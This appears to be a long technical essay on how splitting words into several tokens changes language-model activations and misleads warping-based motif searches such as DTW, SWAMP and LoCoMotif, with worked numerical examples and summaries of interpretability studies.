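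A vector can also contain the information needed to reconstruct a word before it resembles the vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into two to five pieces and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's input embedding. In Llama 2-7B, this worked reliably only from about layer 8, and peaked at over 80% around layer 15. Patching gives a much earlier figure because the remaining layers can continue processing the vector. A distance-based method such as DTW compares only the vectors at the recorded layer, so it may find little resemblance at layer 2 even when later layers reconstruct the word correctly.

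### Words that have no token of their own

Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as a single token, because measuring canonicity requires a whole-word vector to compare against. The words that tokenizers split in ordinary text, such as rare words, technical terms and surnames, have no such vector. It is not known whether the same mechanism handles them, though two other studies suggest that something similar happens.

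Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer normally splits and extracted the vector at the last piece. They then prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with this vector inserted in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. It had received only one vector, so that vector must have contained enough information to identify all the pieces.

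For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. It's also possible that the vectors represented these words in a form the model couldn't use as input.

Feucht and colleagues studied what information is lost at the last token of natural words. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current token after the early layers, but at the last position of a multi-token word, their accuracy fell sharply for both the current token and the ones before it. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and think it happens because a representation of the whole word replaces those of its pieces.

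A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model may have stored it in a form the probe can't detect. But erasure at the last position fits well with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the full word is often decodable there.

The same erasure occurs at the end of names such as "Star Wars", whose parts are whole words. Detokenization can therefore build units larger than a word. Feucht and colleagues used erasure in Llama-3-8b to search text for such units and found phrases such as "gold medalists". But the search missed nearly all multi-token words, so it can't reliably list the units a model uses.

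### How far apart the two versions remain

Even after successful detokenization, the split and whole versions of a word differ somewhat in their hidden vectors, by an amount that depends partly on training. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference layer by layer in a Llama model with about one billion parameters. They sampled 50 non-canonical splits of each of the 1,000 most frequent English words and calculated the average normalised distance between the hidden vectors for the canonical and non-canonical versions.

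Fine-tuning the original model on word puzzles with randomly varied splits brought its representations of differently tokenized versions of a word closer together, especially in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning with canonical tokens did not. Training on varied splits also made the model's answers more robust to unusual tokenizations.

Two models with the same architecture and vocabulary can differ in how similarly they represent a split word and the same word unsplit, depending on which splits they saw in training. The text and tokenizer alone therefore don't determine the distance between the two representations. A tolerance that lets a motif search match the two versions in one model may be too strict in another.

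Steger and colleagues sampled uniformly from all possible splits, and most ways of splitting a long word use many small pieces. Their averages therefore reflect heavily fragmented words more than the two- or three-token splits common in English.

### What the earlier positions hold

The token positions before the last one can't represent the whole word unless the model has guessed it early. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 real words and 10,000 invented ones made by shuffling the real words' tokens. A classifier that used the vector at the last token told the two groups apart with up to 89% accuracy. With the vector at the second-to-last token, in words of three or more tokens, it reached only 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

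Feucht and colleagues also found no erasure at the earlier tokens of names. For example, the identity of "Star" in "Star Wars" remains readable at that token.

These positions do carry information, though. Busigin and Pinter compared words such as "anticipation" and "participation", which they split into "ant" or "part" followed by "ic", "ipa" and "tion". They replaced the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from the paired run that failed. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so the replacement could only change the information those positions had received from the first token.

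Replacing the middle position in three-token words lowered canonicity at the last position by up to 9%, and replacing all the middle positions at once in five-token words lowered it by up to 21%. The middle positions were therefore passing on information about the first token. Each one did this within a window of two or three layers, which came about one layer later for each position further along the word.

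The drops are modest because the last position can also take information directly from the first token, and because the middle positions can partly compensate for one another. In five-token words, replacing all the middle positions together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Once a word is complete, the model seems to make little use of the positions of its earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B new single-token entries for words that it normally splits. They built each entry from the vector at the word's last token, then adjusted the entries with a short round of training. On Wikipedia text, the model's overall accuracy at predicting the next token barely changed, from 52.2% to 51.9%. They added only words that they had managed to decode, so the result may not hold for other words.

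The vectors for the word's earlier tokens are still in the activation sequence at every layer, and the model keeps updating them. An intermediate token's vector contains information about that token and some about the tokens before it. In later layers, it probably also contains a prediction of what follows, because the model is trained to predict the next token at each position.

This casts doubt on the earlier example's assumption that the vectors at all three pieces of "thanks" would lie close to the vector for the whole word. In a real model, only the vector at the last piece, "ks", is likely to match it closely, and the splits of "advanced" show that even the last piece can fail to match.

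## Do extra tokens change the computation or only its apparent speed?

In the "thanks" example, the warping path has a slope of 3 over the split word. A researcher who knows about the extra tokens still has to decide what that slope means.

One view is that splitting a word into more tokens spreads the same computation over more steps. On this view, the model assembles the word at its last token and then continues as it would have with the whole word, leaving one or two extra vectors. If so, a comparison that ignores speed should match the two versions. The opposing view is that the extra tokens change the computation, because each one passes through every layer and moves later words further from the text before the split. Matching the two versions would then treat a change in the computation as a change in speed.

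### What an extra token adds

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, set out the arithmetic. If a prompt has T tokens and someone inserts M more, every layer gains M vectors. In a causal model, the number of attention scores per head rises from

T(T + 1) / 2 to (T + M)(T + M + 1) / 2

Splitting "thanks" into three tokens in "thanks for the help" raises the number of attention scores per head from 10 to 21. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes extra tokens as adding width to a model, whereas running the same layers repeatedly adds depth.

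The distances change less than these totals might suggest. "Help" comes three positions after "thanks" in the canonical version, and it still comes three positions after "ks", where the model assembles the split word. Only the text before "thanks" is further from "help", by two positions.

On both views, the model does more arithmetic on a word that is split into several tokens. They differ on whether the extra arithmetic affects what the model does next, and researchers can test that first by looking at the model's answers.

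### Most answers survive a different split

Zheng and colleagues ran three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained on example requests and replies, on 20 benchmarks. They split the prompts either at random, always more finely than the canonical tokenization, or into single characters. This is how much of their canonical performance the models kept on average:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
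|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The Qwen result is the best behavioural evidence for the same-computation view. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 78.8% when every character was its own token, even though this made the prompts several times as long in tokens. In general, performance fell as the number of tokens rose relative to the canonical tokenization.

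These percentages somewhat overstate how much performance is kept, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. OLMo's accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a science test that usually offers four options, dropped from 85.4% to 36.4% with single-character tokens. That counts as keeping 43% of its performance, but guessing alone would give an accuracy of about 25%.

A model could also get similar average scores with canonical and non-canonical tokens by answering different questions correctly. Ghosh and Jyothi compared answers to individual ARC questions and found that, in English, the models mostly got the same ones right. The odds of a correct answer with non-canonical tokens were about 30 times higher when the answer with canonical tokens was correct, after adjusting for how finely the canonical tokenizer had split the question.

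Even so, two runs can reach the same answer in different ways. Zheng and colleagues found signs of this in base models, which haven't had instruction tuning. Given a prompt split into single characters, the base versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 produced badly garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in the models' replies were among the 10,000 most common English words.

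The base models did recognise the words. When asked to repeat an unusually split word, the Llama base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. Zheng and colleagues think both models take the unusual split for a misspelling, but the base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently to messy requests.

To test this explanation, they showed the models a correctly spelled word with a non-canonical split next to a real misspelling, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. These results fit their explanation, but a model that was bad at spotting misspellings would also score near 50%.

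In the base models, at least, the split clearly changed more than the number of steps. The model can identify a word and still continue differently because of how the tokenizer split it. The activations for two versions of a word may therefore share its meaning but differ in something like its apparent spelling. A distance between whole vectors combines meaning and apparent spelling in one number.

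### Some splits improve the answer

If a different split only changed the pace, it shouldn't make a model better at anything. Zheng and colleagues found four tasks on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better with non-canonical tokens:

| Task | Non-canonical split | Canonical accuracy | Non-canonical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
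| Choosing a description of some code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Threes, right-aligned | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three results are hard to interpret because the experiment can't separate two effects of using single characters. Single characters make the spelling easier for the model to read, which Zheng and colleagues suggest as the explanation, and they also add many positions.

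The arithmetic result is easier to interpret because the token count didn't change. Llama's tokenizer splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. The right-aligned version is 8, 492, 079 and 913, which is also four tokens. Right alignment nearly doubled accuracy without adding tokens, so the gain must come from where the boundaries fall.

Equal token counts don't guarantee equal computations. If a time-warping comparison matched the two versions token by token, the warping path would have a slope of 1 throughout. A researcher would then see no difference in speed, even though one version usually gets the sum wrong and the other usually gets it right.

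### English is an easy case

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B, relative to each model's canonical score. Splitting text into single characters reduced it by 41%, 16% and 21%. Losses tended to be smaller in English and other languages with a lot of training text, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian were among the languages with larger losses.

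They also tried to find out whether the extra tokens or the moved boundaries were to blame. They repeated the ARC questions using only non-canonical splits whose length was within 5% of the canonical version. Some of the results for splits that were up to 5% longer were:

| Language | Canonical accuracy | Non-canonical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
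| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the gap largely persists when length is nearly equal, so length alone can't explain it. That seems right for Hungarian and Arabic, but too strong in general. With length nearly equal, the average loss across the 24 languages with a result was about 2.8 points. Judging by the canonical scores, the model seems to have been Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points on the same benchmark with unrestricted random splits. More than half of the loss therefore seems to disappear, although the two sets of languages aren't quite the same.

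Even this control doesn't show how much of the loss came from length, because it reduced both the number of extra tokens and the number of moved boundaries. A split that adds hardly any tokens usually keeps most of the canonical boundaries. The control does establish that moving boundaries can hurt a model when the token count barely changes, while the arithmetic result showed that moving them can help.

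In another experiment, they represented each sentence by the final-layer activation vector at its last token, then searched for the nearest vector among sentences in another language. In all three models, the nearest vector was the correct translation more often with canonical tokens than with random or single-character splits. Single-character splits generally affected Chinese, Japanese and Korean less, and they affected Thai the most.

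This is a problem for the same-computation view, because every word in the sentence is complete by the last token. If the model had assembled the words from their tokens and then processed them as usual, the final vector should have been nearly unchanged. But the final vector also reflects how the last word was split, and that word's last token may sometimes represent it poorly. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from earlier words.

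### Can a model use the extra positions?

The experiments on splits change both which tokens represent the text and how many there are. Research on filler tokens comes closer to changing only the number. In this research, meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, are added to a prompt. If they improve a model's answers, the model must be able to do something useful at positions that carry no new information.

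*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that early tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit from filler tokens on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. Other researchers had more success when they trained models to use special "pause" tokens.

More recent models can benefit without such training. Jang and colleagues added between 16 and 8,192 spaces, full stops, dashes or other filler tokens to the prompts of models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, gained up to 12.4 percentage points in accuracy. That was the best result from many combinations of filler and length, so a typical gain would be smaller. Larger models gained less. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

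The gains can be large in much bigger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, by putting filler between a question and its answer. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
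| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in the name of a city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally, and scrambled sequences helped less. The largest Qwen 3 model, however, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

Brauer and colleagues examined the model's computation at the dots with the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as though it were the model's final output. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

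They then checked whether the model relied on this information. They took two prompts that asked for different facts but added the same number to them, and copied the model's stored attention data at the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the prompt the data came from rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler positions held results that affected the answer.

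The equation task is particularly relevant to tempo. Without filler, the model worked through the chain of values at a single position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order by depth but were spread across the dots. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison averaged over 500 examples of one task.

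If the pattern holds up, it is the closest known case to one computation running over more steps, and it also produced better answers. The two views are compatible here because the model seems to follow the same procedure over more token positions, which lets it complete the procedure more often. A steep slope in the warping path over those dots would reflect a real increase in the number of positions the procedure takes.

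Theory also gives a reason to expect extra positions to change the computation. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can compute more functions if it has pause tokens. In one version of the proof, the model can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, the class that shallow logic circuits of moderate size can compute, unless it has enough pause tokens to compute them all. In experiments, two-layer models with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string had an odd number of ones, while models without them appeared unable to learn this.

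But a split word adds fewer tokens than filler can, and in a different place, which probably limits what its extra positions can do. The proof allows the number of pause tokens to grow with the length of the input, whereas a split word typically adds one or two. Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler placed before the question, presumably because a causal model can't use the question at positions that come before it. A split word usually falls within the question, so its extra positions can use only part of it.

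The filler results therefore show that models can use extra positions for useful computation, but not that they do so when an ordinary word is split into several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2-7B makes little use of a word's earlier tokens once the word is complete, which suggests that models usually don't use the extra positions this way.

### Does the model count tokens or words?

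An extra token can affect the computation even if the model does nothing useful at that token, because it puts earlier words further from later ones. The size of the effect depends on how the model tracks distance. Splitting a later word into more tokens will weaken an earlier word's influence if that influence fades with each token, but may make no difference if the influence lasts until the end of the sentence.

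In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) measured the integration window, the stretch of text that can influence a model's response at a given point. They call a window position-yoked if it spans a fixed number of positions, and structure-yoked if it depends on linguistic boundaries, such as the end of a sentence, however far away they are.

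Their method is to replace one word and see how far the effect reaches. They ran GPT-2 on a passage, swapped the word at position k for another plausible word, and ran the model again. For each unit, meaning a single number in a layer's activation vectors, they measured how much its value changed Δ positions later. The integration window is the average of these changes:

θ(Δ) = (1 / IK) Σᵢ Σₖ | aᵢ(k + Δ) − aᵢᵏ*(k + Δ) |

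Here aᵢ is the unit's activation in the original version of passage i, aᵢᵏ* is its activation after the swap at position k, and I and K are the numbers of passages and swaps. After dividing by θ(0), the change at the swapped word itself, they found that the windows had a consistent shape:

θ(Δ) / θ(0) ≈ c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c)e⁻ᵇᐞ

The first term is a power law, which leaves a long tail of weak influence, and the second is an exponential, which fades quickly. The median b fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6. One word after the swap, the exponential part would therefore be about 1% of its initial value in layer 2 but about 50% in layer 6. The power law's share, c, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Later layers therefore combine information over longer stretches of text. An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows, so the model learns this pattern from language.

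To find out whether the windows followed sentence boundaries, they joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed all punctuation and capital letters. They recorded Θ(j, k), the average change at position j after a swap at position k, and calculated

δ(k) = average over j of [ Θ(j, k) − Θ(j − 1, k − 1) ]

Both terms involve the same distance, j − k. For example, let k be word 13, the first word of the second sentence, and let j be word 16. The first term measures the effect of word 13 on word 16, within the same sentence. The second measures the effect of word 12 on word 15, across the sentence boundary. δ would be zero if only distance mattered, and will be positive if the boundary reduces the influence of earlier words.

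The boundary metric is the value of δ at sentence boundaries. In GPT-2, its median rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The windows were therefore almost entirely position-yoked in early layers and partly structure-yoked in later ones. Even in the later layers, a word's influence declined with distance within a sentence. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found a similar rise in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions. They also found it in GPT-2 with shorter and longer sentences and with noun phrases.

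### A control that hides the answer

Skrill and Norman-Haignere noticed that the last word of a sentence had slightly more tokens on average than other words. This could have created a false boundary effect, because the extra tokens would increase the distance between the two sentences. They therefore used only sentences in which every word was a single token.

Using only single-token words was a good way to remove the confound from the experiment, but it also means that a distance of three words is always a distance of three tokens. The experiment can show that early layers depend on distance and that later layers also depend on sentence boundaries, but not whether the distance is in tokens or words.

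The difference could be large. If a swap takes place three words before the point of measurement, the exponential part of its influence would be about 12% of its initial value, using the median value of b in layer 6. If one of the words in between takes three tokens instead of one, the distance is still three words but grows to five tokens. This part of the influence stays at 12% if its decay depends on distance in words, but falls to about 3% if it depends on distance in tokens.

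Position encodings give some reason to expect that models measure context in tokens rather than words. GPT-2's learned position vectors and Llama's rotary encoding both number the tokens, and neither marks where words begin. But a model learns how far back to look from text in which words vary in length, so it could learn to allow for that variation. Once it has combined a word's tokens at the last one, later layers can use information about the whole word.

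A token-based window would disrupt a warping comparison more than the extra vectors do. DTW can match three steps to one, but it can't restore context that has faded because of the extra distance. The vectors for later, unsplit words would also differ between the two recordings. The problem should be smaller in layers that follow sentence boundaries more closely, since an extra token inside a sentence doesn't move the sentence's boundaries. This is an inference from the single-token results, and only a test with split words could confirm it.

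### Punctuation and sentence boundaries

It's also unclear what marks a boundary for the model. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured integration windows from a model's predictions instead of its activations. They gave 100 words of English or Chinese text to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B and asked for the next word. They kept the last 1 to 20 words intact, removed, shuffled or randomly replaced everything before them, and measured how far the prediction moved from the full-text prediction.

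The prediction changed less as the intact part of the text grew longer, and the size of the change dropped sharply once the intact part extended back past the start of the current sentence. Words in the same sentence therefore mattered more than earlier words at a similar distance. An untrained GPT-2 did not show this effect.

When Liu and Ding removed the last punctuation mark from the text, the boundary effect nearly disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Skrill and Norman-Haignere, which found a boundary effect after removing all punctuation. One possible explanation is that they mostly joined unrelated sentences, so an abrupt change of topic could have marked the boundary. The effect was somewhat smaller when they used natural paragraphs. Another possible explanation is that they looked at individual units, which may respond to a boundary without changing the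 model's prediction very much. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same text.

If punctuation is the main signal, later layers may be structure-yoked only where the text has clear markers. Two prompts with the same wording but different punctuation could have different windows, and the punctuation would usually take up token positions too. Liu and Ding measured distance in words, so their results can't show whether the models count tokens.

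### Stretching the sound

Hearing researchers can distinguish the two kinds of window more directly by playing the same sound at different speeds. When the sound slows down, a window that covers a fixed amount of time will stay the same length, while one that follows the structure of the sound will stretch.

Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, measured neurons' integration windows in ferrets, meaning the span of sound that affects a neuron's response. They played short segments of sound in two orders, so that each segment had different neighbours. If a neuron's window is shorter than the segment, its response will at some moment be the same in both orders, because the neighbouring sounds fall outside the window. The windows ranged from about 15 to 150 milliseconds. They stayed almost the same when the researchers stretched and compressed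 speech and ferret calls by a factor of two, so the windows seem to depend on time rather than on the structure of the sound.

The speech recognition model DeepSpeech2, an artificial network, gave the opposite result. When Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) stretched and compressed its input, the windows in its later layers expanded and contracted with the sound, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere recount. We therefore cannot assume either outcome for a language model.

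Splitting words into more tokens is the closest text equivalent to slowing a recording, since it lengthens the token sequence without changing the wording. No published study appears to have measured integration windows this way. The results would be harder to interpret than those for sound. Sabat and colleagues could slow a recording without changing its pitch, but replacing "advanced" with "ad" and "vanced" changes which tokens the model receives as well as how many.

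## How do token-count differences mislead a warping-invariant search?

A motif search uses only the recorded vectors, with no labels for whether each step was a whole word or a piece of one, so it treats extra tokens like any other steps. The result depends on what the model does at those tokens, and a small constructed example shows two possibilities.

### A constructed example

Suppose each state is one number instead of a vector, and the distance between two states is their absolute difference. Prompt A has four words, each a single token, and produces the states (0, 1, 0, 2). Prompt B has the same wording, but its second word takes three tokens.

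If the model just holds the second word's state at all three tokens, B is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2). The warping distance is 0, but the warping path has a slope of 3 at the split word, as with "thanks", which looks like a threefold slowing.

A model that assembles the word at its last token is more likely to pass through other states first. Let B now be (0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2), where 3 and 2 are the states at the first two pieces and 1 is the finished word. The accumulated costs are:

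| R | b₁ = 0 | b₂ = 3 | b₃ = 2 | b₄ = 1 | b₅ = 0 | b₆ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| a₂ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| a₃ = 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| a₄ = 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The path is the same as before, but its total distance is now 3, because A's second word has to match the 3 (distance 2) and the 2 (distance 1) as well as the finished word.

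Prompt C runs a different computation, (0, 1, 1, 2), on four single-token words. It differs from A only at the third word, so it costs 1. The false match therefore ranks above the true one. Longer paths add up more costs, so a researcher might try dividing by path length, but the order stays the same:

| Compared with A | DTW cost | Steps in path | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, state held | 0 | 6 | 0 |
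| B, word assembled | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C, different computation | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

A and C also have a five-step path with the same cost, which would give 0.20. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) describes another way to normalize, which counts each diagonal move twice and divides by the combined length of the two sequences. This gives 0.4 for the assembled version of B and 0.125 for C.

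The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the two intermediate states had been 1.2 and 1.1, they would have added only 0.3, and B would have ranked first. How often real activations resemble the original example is unknown and probably varies by layer.

### What goes wrong

Differences in token count can produce false tempo differences, missed motifs, motifs that group prompts by tokenization, and spurious matches.

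The held version of B gives a false tempo difference. Detecting the mistake requires the token boundaries, because six whole words could produce the same sequence of numbers if the model stayed in one state for three of them. The slope of 3 would then reflect a real difference in how many words the stage lasted.

A motif search can miss the assembled version of B. With a tolerance of 2, it would accept C as a match for A and reject B.

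Even held states can cause a miss, because DTW is not strictly warping-invariant. In *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*, Jain (2019) proved that repeating a state never reduces a sequence's distance to any other sequence, and can increase it. In his example, (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a distance of 0 from each other, but their squared distances from (0, 2) are 1 and 2. The same happens with A, the held version of B, and a fourth prompt, (0, 2, 0, 2), which differs from A only at the second word. The fourth prompt's squared distance is 1 from A but 3 from B, because the difference is counted once for each token of the split word. As Jain points out, this can change which sequence is the nearest neighbour.

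A search can also sort prompts by tokenization. Suppose prompt D runs C's computation on the same words, but its second word takes three tokens and passes through the same intermediate states as B's. D is then (0, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2). The DTW costs between the four prompts, using the assembled version of B, are:

| | A (whole) | B (split) | C (whole) | D (split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (whole) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
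| B (split) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C (whole) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| D (split) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A and B share a computation, as do C and D, but any sensible clustering into two groups would put A with C and B with D. A researcher might then look for a difference in meaning between the groups and find a plausible one if the words that split into several tokens were the rare ones.

Loosening the limits on warping to accommodate split words makes spurious matches more likely. For example, two prompts without split words might produce the states (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2, 2), with the model changing state after three words in the first and after one in the second. The distance between them is 4 step by step, 2 if the path may stray one position from the diagonal, and 0 if it may stray two. Matching A with the held version of B requires letting the path stray two positions. That setting therefore also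 removes the difference between an early and a late change of state, which may be what the researcher wanted to study.

### Ways to limit warping

Global limits restrict how far a path can stray, and local limits restrict the moves it can make. Both are meant to rule out extreme stretching, which *Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) calls pathological.

The most common global limit on the warping path is the Sakoe-Chiba band, which keeps the path within w positions of the diagonal. The Itakura parallelogram is wide in the middle and narrows towards both ends, so it would tolerate a word split into several tokens better in the middle of a motif than at the start. This matters for text because a sentence may well begin with a rare name, which tokenizers often split.

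Step patterns set local limits by specifying which moves are permitted and how they are weighted. The usual pattern lets a step in one sequence match any number of steps in the other. *shapeDTW* (2016) compares it with four others. One penalizes diagonal moves, and the other three can skip steps. Skipping might help with split words, because a path could jump over the intermediate pieces to the one that completes the word.

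On the token axis, all of these limits are measured in tokens, so a researcher who intends to allow "a little variation in timing" is also deciding how many tokens a word may be split into.

### Fixed-length windows

Alaee and colleagues call their search algorithm SWAMP. The user chooses the window length L and a band width w. The search is exact, meaning it always finds the closest pair of windows under those settings.

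A fixed L misleads the search before any warping takes place. If L is 4, a window covers all of A but only part of B. In the held version of B, the closest window to A is (1, 1, 0, 2), which cuts into the split word and is at a distance of 1. This ties with C, although the whole of B would have matched A perfectly. In the assembled version, the closest window is (2, 1, 0, 2), at a distance of 2, so C is the closer match. These distances are calculated without the normalization described below.

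Using windows of equal length also distorts tempo. Both windows contain L tokens and DTW has to match their last tokens, so the path must end on the diagonal. If the path slows down at a word that is split in one window, it has to speed up somewhere else. A researcher reading the path's slopes could mistake these for two real changes of pace.

SWAMP sets the warping band, w, as an absolute number of steps. Alaee and colleagues used w = 16 with windows of 400 readings for household electricity, and w = 4 with windows of 300 readings for wrist movements. On the token axis, each three-token word matched to a single-token word moves the path two positions further from the diagonal. Eight such words would use up a band of 16, unless words that split into more tokens in the other prompt moved the path back.

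A wider band would leave more room for split words, but it is poorly suited to motif discovery. In an expanded version of their paper, parts of which were not peer-reviewed, Alaee and colleagues recount an argument that the best band width, w, shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Searching a sequence of n steps for one known pattern takes about n comparisons, while searching for any repeated pattern takes about n². More comparisons mean more chances for a loose band to make unrelated windows look alike. By this argument, w should be close to 0 for motif discovery. At w = 0, DTW is ordinary Euclidean distance and can't absorb any extra tokens.

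A wide band also slows the search. SWAMP first calculates a quick lower bound on the distance between two windows, and skips the pair if the bound already exceeds the best distance found. It took about 29 seconds on the electricity data, while calculating every DTW distance took 30 hours. To get the bound, SWAMP draws an envelope around one window, using the highest and lowest values within w steps of each point, and measures how far the other window falls outside it. As w grows, the envelope widens and SWAMP can skip fewer pairs.

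These bounds also make it risky to correct for path length. Some DTW programs divide the distance by path length by default, and Alaee and colleagues warn that this may invalidate their lower bounds. The search could then skip the best pair without any sign of an error.

### Normalization

SWAMP compares z-normalized windows, according to Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues. Z-normalizing a window means subtracting its mean from each value and dividing by its standard deviation, so that two patterns with the same shape can match even if their average level or scale differs. Every token counts equally toward the mean and standard deviation, so a word split into three tokens has three times the influence of a single-token word.

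In the constructed example, z-normalizing each whole prompt separately raises the warping distance from A to the held version of B from 0 to 0.98. The three copies of the second word's state shift B's mean and reduce its standard deviation, so the other words' normalized states no longer match their counterparts in A. The distance is 3.62 for the assembled version and 1.81 for C, so normalization doesn't restore the right order either.

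Normalizing all the prompts with the same mean and standard deviation would help, because identical states would then stay identical. But the search could no longer match patterns with the same shape but a different level or size.

SWAMP also accepts only one number per step, so a researcher would have to choose one component of each activation vector or combine the components into a single measure. Alaee and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they searched recordings of a person spelling Japanese words with eye movements. They used only one axis of the movement, and two different words sometimes looked more alike than two performances of the same word.

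In that experiment, DTW found the repeated word more often than Euclidean distance did, in sentences of 8 to 64 words. But Alaee and colleagues had first rescaled every word to the same length so that they could compare the two methods. The result shows that warping helps with timing differences within words after they had removed the differences in word length.

Some of the errors came from matches across word boundaries. Alaee and colleagues give the example "wombatmangosbatman", in which the "bat" of "wombat" and the "man" of "mangos" form a false match for "batman". A search on the token axis could make similar mistakes by joining the last piece of one word to the first piece of the next.

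### Variable lengths

LoCoMotif avoids several of these problems because it has no fixed window length and accepts many numbers per step. It first calculates the similarity between every pair of steps x and y in the normalized sequence:

s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²)

Identical steps score 1, and the score falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. The algorithm then looks for paths that accumulate a lot of similarity. If a pair of steps scores at least a threshold τ, it adds the score to the running total σ. Otherwise it replaces the total with

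max(0, σ/2 − 2τ)

and a path ends when its total reaches 0. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a path has accumulated 10 from ten perfect matches. Three poor matches in a row reduce the total to 4, then 1, then 0. A few unfamiliar word pieces could therefore cut a long motif in two, and LoCoMotif would discard either part if it was shorter than the minimum length.

This step pattern permits the moves (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), where the two numbers are the steps taken in each sequence. A (1,2) move skips a position in the longer sequence. To align A and B from start to end, the path must take two (1,2) moves and one (1,1) move. In the held version of B, the best path matches the four words of A to positions 1, 3, 5 and 6, with a perfect score of 4. But its slopes are 2, 2 and 1, so the false tempo difference would be a twofold slowing across two words, instead of the threefold slowing at one word found with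 ordinary DTW.

In the assembled version, that path skips position 4, which holds the finished word, and matches A's second word to the unfinished state before it. These states differ by 1, so their similarity is 0.37 and the total is 3.37. C also gets 3.37, because one of its four words differs from A's by 1. Provided τ is low enough to accept a similarity of 0.37, LoCoMotif's path scores can't separate the true match from the false one. (This calculation again leaves out normalization.)

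The limit on slope also means that two occurrences can differ in length by at most a factor of two. The token premium for Bengali over English is within this limit with GPT-4o's tokenizer but far outside it with Qwen2.5's. LoCoMotif could therefore match a typical English sentence to its whole Bengali translation with the first tokenizer but not with the second, however similar the model's states were for the two sentences.

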